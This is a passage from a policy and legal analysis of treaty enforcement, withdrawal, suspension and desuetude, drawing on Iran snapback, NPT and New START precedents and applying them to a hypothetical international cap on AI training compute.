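In March 2026 Russia and China tried to prevent the Council itself from discussing the sanctions. The Council voted 11 to two, with two abstentions, to go ahead, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. Permanent members cannot veto such procedural decisions, but they can veto the mandate of the expert panel meant to investigate violations. Russia and China vetoed its renewal on September 17. The panel had never started work because the two countries had rejected all eight candidates UN staff proposed, according to The National's *Russia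 and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). The committee also still had no chair.

After the veto, the British ambassador said the sanctions still bound every UN member. France was looking for other ways to enforce them, and The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) mentions a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one Western governments and others set up for North Korea. In November the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, reaffirmed its commitment to the sanctions.

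The dispute was still open in December 2026. In a December 2 letter, Iran objected to the Secretary-General's latest report on Resolution 2231, arguing that the resolution no longer existed, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026).

### Whether a penalty should be automatic

An automatic trigger has the advantage of speed, but only once somebody decides to use it. The sanctions returned a month after the E3 notified the Council, whereas the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took four years to suspend Syria's voting rights. But the E3 notified the Council more than five and a half years after starting the dispute procedure.

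Snapback also overcame the veto as its designers intended, since Russia and China could not keep the sanctions lifted. They could still obstruct the committee and the experts, because the resolution had no special voting rule for either. A treaty could extend the reversed vote to such bodies, for instance by appointing inspectors automatically unless the parties vote against them, but it could not make an unwilling government search ships or freeze bank accounts.

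A penalty that nobody can block should also be a more credible threat. Twelve days after the notification, Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA on resuming inspections, though France complained that Iran had still not provided the access or information it wanted. But Iran had been exceeding the limits since 2019 despite the threat. This is weak evidence against automatic penalties in general, because American sanctions had already taken away much of what Iran had gained from the deal, leaving it with less to lose.

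Critics can object that a single permanent member could have restored the sanctions on a false charge, and that the other 14 members of the Security Council could not have stopped it. The E3's long delay suggests that governments hesitate to use such a power when it may destroy an agreement they value. But an accuser that already wants the agreement to fail, as the United States arguably did in 2020, has less reason to hesitate. Requiring two or three complainants, or a report from inspectors, would reduce the risk but take longer.

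Snapback also restored either all of the UN sanctions or none, which may be one reason the E3 waited so long to use it. In February 2020 Iran had 132.7 metric tons of heavy water, a material used in some reactors, when the limit was 130. A participant that considered this significant could have brought back the same six resolutions as for a large stock of 60% enriched uranium. The 30 days did leave time for a settlement, and paragraph 36 also let a complainant stop performing some of its commitments rather than all. Other agreements could attach smaller penalties to smaller violations.

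Better drafting could have prevented much of the argument over standing. The resolution could have said that a state loses the right to complain when it leaves the deal, and whether a complainant must finish the dispute procedure first. It could also have named someone to decide within a few days whether a notification was valid. RUSI's *Snapback* defends the E3's right to act and describes the challenge from two permanent members as a lasting problem for the Council. Clearer wording would not remove that problem, since a powerful state that dislikes the outcome can still deny that the procedure was valid.

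### What an AI agreement could make automatic

An AI agreement could most easily use snapback for benefits that other countries control. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Suppose that the chip-exporting parties to the example agreement lifted such controls for everyone who kept to the cap. A snapback clause might then read:

> If a party notifies the others that it believes another party has exceeded the cap, export controls on AI chips shall apply again to the accused party seven days later, unless 27 parties vote to keep them lifted.

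The short wait leaves time to act before a 29-day run ends. Relief would need votes from 27 of the 40 parties, so any 14 could restore the controls by voting no or staying away. B could not block the restoration, even with a few allies.

The controls would not stop a run that B had already started, because B would keep the chips it had. They would hurt B later, as those chips wore out or became outdated and it could not buy newer ones. That might deter a government that wants to keep up for the next ten years, but probably not one that expects a single powerful model to give it a decisive lead.

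The clause would also have little effect on A if A made its own chips. The agreement would then be as one-sided as the Iran deal, unless B could withhold something A needs, such as minerals for its chip factories. The parties could also make other measures return automatically, such as tariffs, more frequent inspections, or a ban on renting computers in other parties' data centers.

No clause could eliminate a trained model. Inspectors have lost track of Iran's most enriched uranium, but it is a physical material that somebody could find and remove, whereas B could copy a model's files to several countries before the seven days were over.

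For the same reason, letting the cap itself end automatically after a complaint would be dangerous. If A's accusation turned out to be false, exporters could lift the chip controls, and B would have lost some months of purchases. But if the complaint had released all 40 parties from the cap, some of them might already have trained models above it.

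## Leaving without proving a breach: withdrawal, suspension and expiry

Snapback starts with an accusation, but the best-known arms-control treaties since 1963 also let a party leave without accusing anyone. The party decides that events have put its supreme interests at risk, notifies the others and waits a few months. The United States left the INF Treaty this way in 2019, although it could also cite a violation.

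### The origin of the supreme-interests clause

The clause comes from negotiations on banning nuclear tests. On August 27, 1962, the United States and Britain proposed two draft treaties, one against all tests and one that still allowed them underground. Both drafts listed specific grounds for leaving. The American delegate, Arthur Dean, went through the longer list the next day, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962). A party could withdraw from the full ban if it determined that

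- another party had not fulfilled its obligations;
- the promised on-site inspections had not taken place;
- a state outside the treaty had set off a nuclear explosion; or
- somebody had set one off and it was impossible to tell who.

Unless it was leaving over unfulfilled obligations, the party also had to find that its national security was in jeopardy. It then had to request a conference and explain its reasons. It could give notice after at most 60 days and leave no sooner than 60 days after giving notice. The ground covering unidentified explosions would also suit AI, since a powerful model could appear on the internet with no sign of who had trained it.

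When the three governments met in Moscow in July 1963, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted no exit clause. He argued that any state could leave without one if its supreme interests required it, and that saying so in the treaty would make a bad impression on the public. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, needed a clause to get the treaty through the Senate. Gromyko then offered one that allowed withdrawal in "extraordinary circumstances".

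According to the US State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*, Harriman replied that this could mean almost anything. He wanted the clause to allow withdrawal only after a nuclear explosion in one of the prohibited places, with a time limit so that nobody could cite an old explosion. Gromyko refused any wording that pointed at a possible violator, even an unnamed one. Washington told Harriman to hold firm. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* called the Soviet version "totally illusory" because a party could cancel the treaty on 90 days' notice for any reason.

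The same telegram distinguished the power to leave a treaty from the right to leave it. Every state has the power, because nobody can physically force it to keep its promise. It has the right only if another party violates the treaty, international law recognizes an exception, or the treaty itself provides for withdrawal. The department thought that a withdrawal clause did not reduce a state's sovereignty and that it protected the standing of treaties, because a government with a serious reason to leave would not have to break one.

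The Soviets made a small concession on July 20, when Gromyko offered to add that the circumstances had to be "related to the contents of the treaty", according to the US State Department's *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20*. Two days later the negotiators changed "contents" to "subject matter" and "circumstances" to "events" in the English text, but left the Russian text unchanged. The final clause, which Hansard (1963) prints in full, lets each party withdraw on three months' notice. The party only has to decide that "extraordinary events" connected with what the treaty covers have put its supreme interest at risk.

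Under the 1962 draft, a party would also have judged for itself, but on a question of fact, such as whether an explosion had taken place, and others could have shown that it was wrong. Under the 1963 treaty, a party judges its own interests, and that judgment is much harder to refute.

The event Harriman had in mind happened in October 1964, when China, which had not joined the treaty, exploded its first atomic bomb above ground. No party withdrew, so the loose clause did no harm in this case. But the parties also gave up fairly little by staying, because they could still test underground.

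### How long a departing state must wait

Later treaties copied the clause and changed the details.

| Treaty | Notice period | Must the state give reasons? | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Three months | No | Nobody |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT, 1968) | Three months | Yes, to the other parties and the UN Security Council | North Korea |
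| ABM Treaty (1972) | Six months | Yes | United States |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Six months | Yes | United States |
| New START (2010) | Three months | Yes | Nobody |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Twelve months, or longer if the state is then in an armed conflict | Yes | Nobody |

Leaving is hardest under the 2017 nuclear ban treaty. A state that is at war when its twelve-month notice period ends remains bound until it is no longer a party to the conflict. No country with nuclear weapons has joined, so this rule has been little burden to the members so far.

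A notice period gives the other parties time to change the departing state's mind or prepare for its absence, but the departing state can also use that time to prepare. If the example agreement had a three-month notice period, state B could spend those months finishing a huge data center, which the cap does not prohibit, and begin a run above the cap on the day its withdrawal took effect. A twelve-month period would give the other parties longer to respond but also allow B to build more.

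### The United States leaves the ABM Treaty

On December 13, 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the treaty limiting missile defenses. The extraordinary events cited in the notice were efforts by other states and terrorist groups to get weapons of mass destruction, and by some states to build long-range missiles. The United States did not accuse Russia of anything. More than a decade earlier, it had stayed in the treaty even though the Soviet Union was violating it with its radar near Krasnoyarsk.

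The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's withdrawal clause let the United States decide for itself whether the missile threat was extraordinary, though critics could argue that it was not because it had been growing for years. President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but did not contest the United States' right to withdraw. The treaty ended on June 13, 2002, and two days later work began on a site for interceptor missiles in Alaska.

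The withdrawal caused little immediate trouble. In May 2002 the two presidents had signed a new treaty to reduce their deployed warheads, which either side could leave on three months' notice without giving a reason. But the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads but had never taken effect. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as an answer to the American withdrawal. Russia might have built some of them anyway, so it is hard to tell how much harm the withdrawal did.

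### North Korea's day of notice

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and promised not to make nuclear weapons. In early 1993 the IAEA suspected that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and asked to inspect two sites. The country refused. On March 12 it gave notice of withdrawal, citing an American military exercise with South Korea and the agency's alleged bias.

The United States, Britain and Russia, the treaty's depositaries (keepers of its official documents), questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the subject matter of the treaty, but they had no power to reject the notice. On June 11, with one day of the three months remaining, North Korea announced after talks with the United States that it was suspending its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

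North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with one day of the notice period left, and the suspension lasted almost ten years. In late 2002, a new dispute over uranium enrichment led North Korea to expel the inspectors. On January 10, 2003, it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day.

Whether North Korea's January 2003 withdrawal from the NPT took effect immediately depends on whether its 1993 notice had been revoked or only paused. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but neither that convention nor the NPT mentions pausing one. If North Korea revoked its notice in 1993, it had to give a new one and wait another three months. If pausing is allowed, a state could give notice once and then stay one day from leaving indefinitely, and the other parties would lose the warning that the notice period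 is meant to provide. The view that North Korea needed a new notice is therefore more convincing. But the January announcement may have served as that notice, in which case North Korea left on April 10, 2003, unless the announcement was defective because North Korea did not properly notify every party and give its reasons.

The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never decided whether North Korea's withdrawal took effect. Accepting it would mean admitting that a state could violate the treaty, leave it and then build nuclear weapons without breaking it, while rejecting it would leave the treaty with a nuclear-armed member that attends none of its meetings. At a meeting in 2003, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that the delegates would not have to discuss the question. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the Security Council demanded that it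 retract its announcement of withdrawal. That demand also leaves open whether the withdrawal had taken effect.

Even after a valid withdrawal, North Korea would be responsible under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties for what it did as a member. The Security Council confirmed this principle for the NPT in 2009. It has had little practical effect on North Korea, which is already under heavy sanctions.

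### Russia suspends New START

New START limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, and that November it postponed a meeting of the treaty's joint commission. In January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that both actions failed to comply with the treaty.

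On February 21, Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. The Foreign Ministry said that Russia would keep to the limits on weapons, but Russia stopped sharing data and accepting inspectors.

New START had a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension. Article 57 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to suspend a treaty if the treaty provides for it or if all the parties consent. Neither condition was met, so Russia needed another ground. It accused the United States of a material breach, chiefly over the way Washington had converted some bombers and submarine launch tubes so that they no longer counted toward the limits. It also claimed that American support for Ukraine had fundamentally changed the circumstances. Both claims were weak. The two sides had discussed the conversions for years without Russia treating them as a reason to suspend the treaty, and the American support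 was a response to Russia's own invasion. Russia also did not give the three months' notice that the Vienna Convention normally requires.

Russia could have withdrawn lawfully in the same three months without proving a breach. Suspension probably suited it better, because it ended the inspections at once while both countries kept their limits. Suspension also gave Russia something to offer in later talks.

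The United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid, so in its view Russia was still bound by the treaty and was continuing to violate it. It responded with countermeasures, and in March 2023 stopped giving Russia its twice-yearly figures on warheads and launchers. In June it stopped reporting the location and status of its missiles, withheld flight data from missile tests, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It described these steps as proportionate and reversible, and said it would undo them if Russia complied again. In the INF dispute, by contrast, the United States had suspended the treaty itself.

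The countermeasures did not bring Russia back, and they left each side knowing less about the other. In a January 2025 report, the State Department judged that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. On-site inspections might have allowed the department to determine whether it had.

New START lapsed in February 2026. It allowed one extension of up to five years, which the US and Russian presidents had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides keep to the treaty's limits for another year, but they reached no formal agreement. Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, names two main obstacles to a longer-lasting solution: Russia's war in Ukraine, and American doubts about whether the US arsenal was large enough given the nuclear buildup by China, which was not a party to the treaty.

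Because New START expired, nobody had to decide who had broken it. Expiry is convenient when the parties cannot agree on a violation, but an end date also helps those who want the limits gone. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that AI developers who expected an agreement to expire would prepare beforehand for a surge of development. They would also know when to lobby against renewal.

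### Reagan drops the SALT II limits

A government can drop a political pledge even more easily. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which limited missiles and bombers, in 1979. The Senate never approved it, partly because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months after the signing. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan nevertheless promised not to undercut the agreement as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

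On May 27, 1986, Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its nuclear forces on the SALT limits. He accused the Soviet Union of testing a prohibited new missile, the SS-25, and of encoding test data that it should have left readable. The Soviet Union replied that the SS-25 was a permitted modernization of an older missile. If a treaty in force had imposed the limits, this dispute might have determined whether Reagan's decision was lawful. Since none did, the dispute mattered only for persuading Congress and the allies, many of whom objected. The Senate had never approved SALT II, which would have expired at the end of 1985 anyway.

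No notice period applied, but the United States did not exceed the limits until November 28, when the Air Force put another B-52 bomber with cruise missiles into service. A week later, the Soviet Union announced that it would keep to the limits for the time being. The limits still had some influence after the pledge ended, perhaps because neither side wanted to pay for a faster arms race.

### Treaties without an exit clause

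The example agreement has no rule on leaving, so the Vienna Convention's default rules apply. Article 54 lets a party leave at any time if all the others consent. Any one of the other 39 parties could therefore block State A's withdrawal under this article by refusing consent.

Under Article 56, a party may not leave without that consent unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, the party must give at least twelve months' notice.

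In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human-rights treaty with no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that it would need the consent of all the other parties. The committee that oversees the covenant added that the covenant's drafters had left out an exit clause deliberately, since they had allowed withdrawal in a protocol adopted at the same time. It also reasoned that the rights belong to the people living in a country, so their government cannot take them away by leaving. North Korea later resumed sending reports to the committee.

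A compute cap is a harder case. State A could argue that nearly every major arms-control treaty since 1963 has allowed withdrawal, and that governments would therefore never accept such limits without a way out. The other parties could use the same history against A, since negotiators who knew of those clauses and left one out presumably did so deliberately. Their argument seems slightly stronger, because Article 56 puts the burden on the state that wants to leave. But a court could rule either way, and A would be training models while the case was pending.

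### When an outsider overtakes the parties

A party might also argue that the world has changed too much for the treaty to bind it. Lawyers call this doctrine *rebus sic stantibus* ("things standing thus"). Article 62 allows the argument only if the change is fundamental and the parties did not foresee it. The old circumstances must also have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must "radically" transform the extent of the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change that it caused through its own violation.

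International courts have rarely accepted the argument that a fundamental change of circumstances releases a state from a treaty. In 1973 the International Court of Justice rejected Iceland's claim that new fishing techniques had released it from an agreement with Britain to let the court decide disputes over fishing limits. In the Danube case, the court rejected Hungary's claim that the fall of communism, new environmental knowledge and the poor economics of the dams amounted to a fundamental change. The argument's main success is the European Community's suspension of trade concessions to Yugoslavia during the civil war. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) notes that scholars disagree about the doctrine's validity and its use in practice.

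Finke suggests that one likely candidate for meeting the test in an AI agreement is a non-member state gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. Suppose a country that never joined the example agreement buys chips for three years and then trains a model with 10^27 operations, a hundred times the cap. State A wants to respond with its own model.

A could probably show that the change is fundamental and that its consent depended on the old situation. It agreed to the cap mainly because B did, and would have been very unlikely to do so if an equally strong rival had been outside the agreement. The parties could make this easier to prove by stating in the preamble that the agreement rests on their joint lead in AI.

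A would have more trouble showing that the parties did not foresee the change. Anyone who negotiates a cap on AI training will ask what happens if an outsider ignores it, and the published literature already discusses this. A could reply that the negotiators foresaw the general risk but not that this country would catch up so quickly. But if that were enough, almost any event would count as unforeseen, because nobody predicts every detail.

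A would also struggle to show that its obligations have changed. It still has to keep its training runs below 10^25 operations, although doing so is now more dangerous. In the Icelandic case, the court required the burden to have increased so much that performance had become essentially different from what the state originally undertook. A could argue that it agreed to share a limit with its main rivals and now has to accept inferiority to one of them. This is A's best argument, and it is not absurd, but a court that held Hungary to its treaty after the end of communism there would probably reject it.

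A supreme-interests clause would easily cover the same case. An outsider's giant model is plainly related to the agreement's subject matter, and A would only need to decide that the model was extraordinary and threatened A's supreme interests. It would not matter whether the parties had foreseen it.

### How common exit clauses are

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied how governments design exit clauses, using a random sample of 142 treaties from the United Nations' published collection. According to Helfer's summary in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, about 60% of the treaties had an exit clause. Human-rights agreements almost always had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not, so the famous arms-control treaties are unusual among security agreements in having one. Most of these treaties had only two parties, and Helfer suspects that exit clauses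 are more common in treaties with more parties.

The usual notice period was twelve or six months, and most clauses did not require a party to give a reason for withdrawing. Koremenos and Nau expected longer notice periods in treaties with an enforcement problem, where each party is tempted to cheat while the others comply. They expected longer waiting periods, the time that must pass before a party may withdraw at all, in treaties with a commitment problem, where a government may later be tempted to go back on its own promise. The sample supported both expectations.

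Arms control has a severe enforcement problem, yet its best-known treaties have short notice periods. Finke proposes a four-month notice period for an AI agreement and places it at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in the study. The NPT and New START require only three months. One explanation is that governments fear being stuck in a treaty while a rival arms itself more than they fear a sudden departure. If so, the pattern in the wider sample may not be a good guide to what A and B would accept.

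States do withdraw from treaties, though not often. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004. They involved only 191 of the 5,416 treaties (3.5%), an average of about eight withdrawals from each of the 191.

### Whether leaving should be easy

An exit clause can make a government that is unsure how an agreement will turn out more willing to join and to accept stricter limits. Harriman's instructions in 1963 are good evidence for this, since the United States would probably not have ratified the test ban without a right to withdraw. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes a related theory that exit clauses with long notice periods should attract members to environmental treaties because they also make it harder for others to enjoy the benefits and then leave suddenly.

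The harm begins before anyone leaves. If B expects that A may go at any time, it has less reason to invest in complying, and might keep a large data center idle in case A does leave. Helfer also points out that states use threats of exit as leverage. The United States left the International Labour Organization in 1977 and came back in 1980, after pressing it to change. A's threat to leave the example agreement would be powerful, but a state with half a percent of the chips would gain little by threatening to leave.

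Forbidding exit does not remove these problems, because a determined government may find another way out. The 1997 treaty against landmines does not let a withdrawal take effect while the departing state is at war. In 2025 Ukraine, which was fighting Russia, announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. Several other parties objected that the treaty does not allow suspension. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model, in which it is never best to rule out exit completely, even though the possibility of exit makes it best to cooperate somewhat less at the start.

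For a compute cap, the parties could keep the grounds for leaving broad and be strict about the procedure:

> A party may withdraw if it decides that its supreme interests are at risk because of extraordinary events connected with the subject matter of this agreement. It must notify all other parties of those events six months before withdrawing, and admit inspectors until it leaves. A party that cancels or pauses its notice must begin a new six-month period if it later decides to withdraw.

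The rule on pausing would prevent another dispute like the one over North Korea's last day of notice. If A gave notice, B could give its own the next day and would be free of the agreement one day after A. A longer notice period would therefore not lengthen A's legal head start, but it would give B more time to get chips and electricity ready and both of them more time to negotiate.

The clause would still let A leave with every chip it had bought as a member. After North Korea's withdrawal, several governments proposed that a state leaving the NPT be required to return or stop using nuclear equipment it had acquired under the treaty. Chip exporters could write a similar condition into their sales contracts, though they would have trouble enforcing it against a country that had decided its supreme interests were at stake.

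## When widespread violation ends an agreement among many states

Under general treaty law, no number of violations ends a treaty. If 12 of the example agreement's 40 parties exceeded the cap and none of them withdrew, the agreement would still be in force with all 40 parties. The same would be true, at least on paper, if 30 parties exceeded the cap. The other parties might be free to stop performing the agreement, but even if every party stopped, they could resume without negotiating and ratifying a new one.

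How far one party's violation frees the others depends on the kind of promise they made.

### Reciprocal, integral and interdependent obligations

In the 1950s Gerald Fitzmaurice, who led the International Law Commission's work on treaties, sorted the obligations in multilateral treaties into three types. Pauwelyn's *A Typology of Multilateral Treaty Obligations* (2003) traces how this classification later developed.

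Reciprocal obligations apply between pairs of states. For example, one country protects another's embassy and expects the same in return, and neither cares much how the other treats a third country's diplomats. If one stops, the other may stop too, but only toward that state.

An integral obligation binds each party regardless of what the others do, so even widespread violation releases no one from it. The standard example is the ban on genocide, since one state's genocide cannot entitle another to commit its own. Fitzmaurice, in his *Fourth report on the Law of Treaties* (1959), called the force of such an obligation "self-existent, absolute and inherent" for each party.

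A treaty's obligations are interdependent when each party performs them only because all the others do, as in disarmament. Fitzmaurice thought a fundamental breach of such a treaty should let the other parties end it entirely.

The Vienna Convention does not name the three types, but Article 60 treats them differently. A specially affected party may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator, which suits reciprocal obligations. The exception for humanitarian treaties protects some integral obligations, though fewer than Fitzmaurice had wanted. For interdependent obligations, Article 60(2)(c) lets any party except the violator suspend the treaty "with respect to itself". Fitzmaurice would have allowed more than suspension, which leaves the treaty in existence.

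Suppose B exceeds the cap, and A and 20 of the small parties suspend the agreement in response. The other 18 may continue the agreement, and B must still keep its promise to them to stay under the cap.

It can be hard to tell which type an obligation belongs to. According to Pauwelyn, even the commission once cited Article 60(2)(c) as an expression of Fitzmaurice's ideas about integral obligations, when it fits the interdependent type. A single AI agreement could also contain all three types. The cap would be interdependent, a promise by two governments to warn each other about incidents would be reciprocal, and a promise never to give terrorists a dangerous model should probably be integral.

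Article 60 is also worded as if there were only one violator. It describes a breach "by one of the parties" and gives rights to "the other parties". With 12 violators, it is unclear whether 11 of them may vote on how to respond to the twelfth. If they may, any of them can block a joint suspension or termination. If not, the 28 states that have kept to the cap decide among themselves.

The 12 could not solve their problem by exempting one another from the cap. Under Article 58, a group of parties may suspend a treaty among themselves only if this does not affect the other parties' rights. Any side deal to exceed the cap would affect those rights, because the other parties gave up large training runs in return for everybody's restraint.

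### Older clauses that let one state release the others

Before the Vienna Convention, governments often wrote their own rules on how much participation a treaty needed. The Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare had what lawyers call a general participation clause, which meant it applied only if every country fighting in the war was a party. No army therefore had to follow rules that one of its enemies was free to ignore.

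The clause also meant that one small state outside the convention could stop it from applying to everyone else. Serbia had never ratified the convention, so strictly speaking it did not apply to the First World War. Governments still appealed to the Hague rules, partly because an older version from 1899 bound most of them. When they revised the Geneva rules on prisoners and the wounded in 1929, they left out any such clause. The new conventions bound the parties among themselves even if a non-party was fighting alongside them.

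The 1907 clause came up again after the Second World War, at the Nuremberg tribunal that tried leading Nazi officials, because several of the countries in that war had not joined the convention either. The tribunal found that by 1939 the Hague rules had become customary law, which bound Germany whether or not the convention applied. A new cap on AI training would have no customary law behind it, so if a general participation clause stopped the cap from applying, states could be left with no binding limit on training.

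The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, releases states from their duties more narrowly. France, Britain, the Soviet Union and dozens of other states joined it with reservations, which are statements limiting the duties they accepted. Under France's reservation, the protocol would automatically stop binding France toward any enemy whose armed forces or allies violated it. For these states, the ban was in effect a promise not to use such weapons first.

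France would still have owed the ban to every other party. Fitzmaurice later proposed a similar limit for treaties in general. Under his 1959 draft, one party's failure to perform would justify an equivalent failure by the others, but only toward that party and only while its failure lasted.

Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s. All four countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol, and it survived both wars. Its reservations would be hard to copy for AI, because a government can resume using gas against one enemy alone but cannot train a model above the cap against only one country.

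Any party to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 could end it for all of them, even if none had violated it, by giving two years' notice without stating a reason. The treaty limited the battleships of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy, and was to last at least until the end of 1936. Japan, which was allowed 315,000 of the treaty's total of 1,715,000 tons of battleships, or about 18%, gave notice on December 29, 1934, and the treaty ended two years later.

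This clause suits an interdependent obligation quite well. Nobody had to prove a breach, and no country remained bound while a main rival was free to build. The United States, Britain and France also had two years to negotiate a successor treaty. But including such a clause in an agreement with 40 parties would be reckless, since a state with half a percent of the chips could end the agreement for everyone.

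Finke draws a different lesson from the Washington treaty, treating its relative success as a reason to omit a right of withdrawal when no outsider could catch up with the members. That seems doubtful, because the treaty gave each party an exit, and a more drastic one than most later treaties have.

Some treaties end when too few parties remain. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, completed in 1966, mention three. The Convention on the Political Rights of Women ends if withdrawals leave fewer than six parties, and two transport conventions set the minimum at five and three respectively. Under Article 55 of the United Nations' Vienna Convention, a treaty without such a clause stays in force even if its membership falls below the number it needed to start.

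These clauses depend on how many states leave. A state that violates a treaty but never withdraws is still a party, so the clauses would not end an agreement that 12 states violated without leaving. Finke also looked at how the main arms-control and environmental treaties end, and found none with specific criteria that would void the whole treaty. A clause ending an AI agreement after a set number of violations would therefore have little precedent.

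### Desuetude

A rule can also lapse because everyone stops following it, which lawyers call desuetude. The International Law Commission considered listing desuetude as a separate ground for ending a treaty and decided against it. In the commission's view, disuse may be the factual cause of a treaty's end, but the legal basis is the parties' consent to abandon the treaty, which their conduct can imply. Desuetude is therefore a form of termination by agreement and requires the tacit consent of every party.

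There are good reasons to require the parties' consent to termination instead of counting violations. Termination takes away every party's rights under the treaty, including those of states that have always complied. If enough violations could end a treaty by themselves, violators could abolish a rule by breaking it, and the states the rule protects would have no say.

Silence is weak evidence of consent. Fitzmaurice's draft required acceptance of another party's failure to perform to be "clear and unmistakable", and failing to protest or retaliate was not enough by itself. The draft never became law, and it dealt with single failures rather than the end of a treaty. But if silence is not enough to excuse one violation, it should hardly be enough to abolish the rule. Under Article 45, a state that stays silent about a breach may lose its right to suspend the treaty over it, but losing that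 right keeps the treaty in force.

Austria is a rare case in which the argument worked. The 1955 treaty that restored its independence prohibited it from having guided missiles and from buying civil aircraft with major German or Japanese parts, such as Airbus planes. In 1990 Austria declared these and several related provisions obsolete. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which had imposed them, did not object.

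France had less success in the 1970s, when Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice over its nuclear tests in the Pacific. They relied partly on a 1928 treaty on settling disputes, which France argued had lapsed with the League of Nations. As a precaution, France also formally withdrew from the treaty while the cases were pending. The court avoided the question, but four judges wrote that the treaty had still been in force when the cases began.

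In the example agreement, one small state could probably prevent desuetude by itself. It would only need to keep filing its annual declaration and object whenever it learned of a forbidden run.

### Dönitz and the submarine rules

The war at sea provides the hardest test of this doctrine. The London Protocol of 1936, which Germany joined, prohibited submarines from sinking a merchant ship before bringing its passengers and crew to safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. The rule first appeared in the London Naval Treaty of 1930 and, unlike that treaty's limits on tonnage, had no end date.

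During the Second World War, several navies ignored the 1936 London Protocol on submarine warfare. German submarines sank neutral merchant ships without warning in zones Germany had declared closed. In May 1940 the British Admiralty ordered its forces to sink all vessels on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The United States waged unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan from its first day in the war, as Admiral Chester Nimitz confirmed in written answers for the trial of Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its whole navy.

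The Nuremberg tribunal did not convict Dönitz over the sinking of armed British merchant ships. It found that sinking neutral ships without warning had violated the protocol, but because of the British order and Nimitz's answers, it did not base his sentence on his breaches of the law of submarine warfare. He received ten years for other crimes.

The tribunal thus treated the rule as law even though at least three navies had broken it for years under orders. If widespread violation had abolished the rule, the tribunal could not have found a breach. The violations affected only the punishment. Military manuals still contain a version of the rule.

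The Dönitz judgment is less helpful for AI agreements than it looks. The judges came from the four main Allied powers, and two of those powers' navies had done much the same as Dönitz. The judges would have found it awkward to punish him for it, and also awkward to declare that submarines may sink civilian ships. The rule also protects sailors and passengers, who should not lose that protection because another navy has killed others. That makes it closer to an integral obligation than to a cap on AI training, which parties accept mainly in return for one another's restraint.

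### Late climate plans under the Paris Agreement

Most parties to the Paris Agreement missed the February 2025 deadline for their new national climate plans. Finke notes that by September only 57 of the 194 parties had filed one. The other 137 (71%) included China, India and the European Union, which together produce more than 40% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

The agreement stayed in force, and nobody seriously argued that it had lapsed. The governments that missed the deadline did not deny that they owed a plan, and dozens of them filed one before the end of the year. The missed duty also mattered less because the agreement lets each country choose its own target. But if 71% of the parties to a compute cap were seven months late with their declarations, inspectors would not know where to look for most of that time.

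### A test with four measures

A court or a meeting of the parties could judge whether an agreement has fallen into disuse from how many parties violate it, what share of the regulated capacity they hold, how long the violations have lasted, and whether governments officially endorse the violations.

The number of violators shows whether the rule is still normal practice. In the example agreement, the 12 small violators make up 30% of the parties but hold only about 6% of the chips, assuming chips are spread evenly among the small parties. State A makes up 2.5% of the parties and holds 50% of the chips.

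The violators' share of computing capacity shows how much restraint the agreement still provides. But it measures only what violators could do, so it can understate the danger when a small party with few chips has already trained a dangerous model.

How long the violations last helps distinguish abandonment of the agreement from a temporary lapse. Although a training run can take only 29 days, the complying parties can wait a year to see whether violations continue before deciding whether to end the agreement for everyone, because they may already suspend it to protect themselves.

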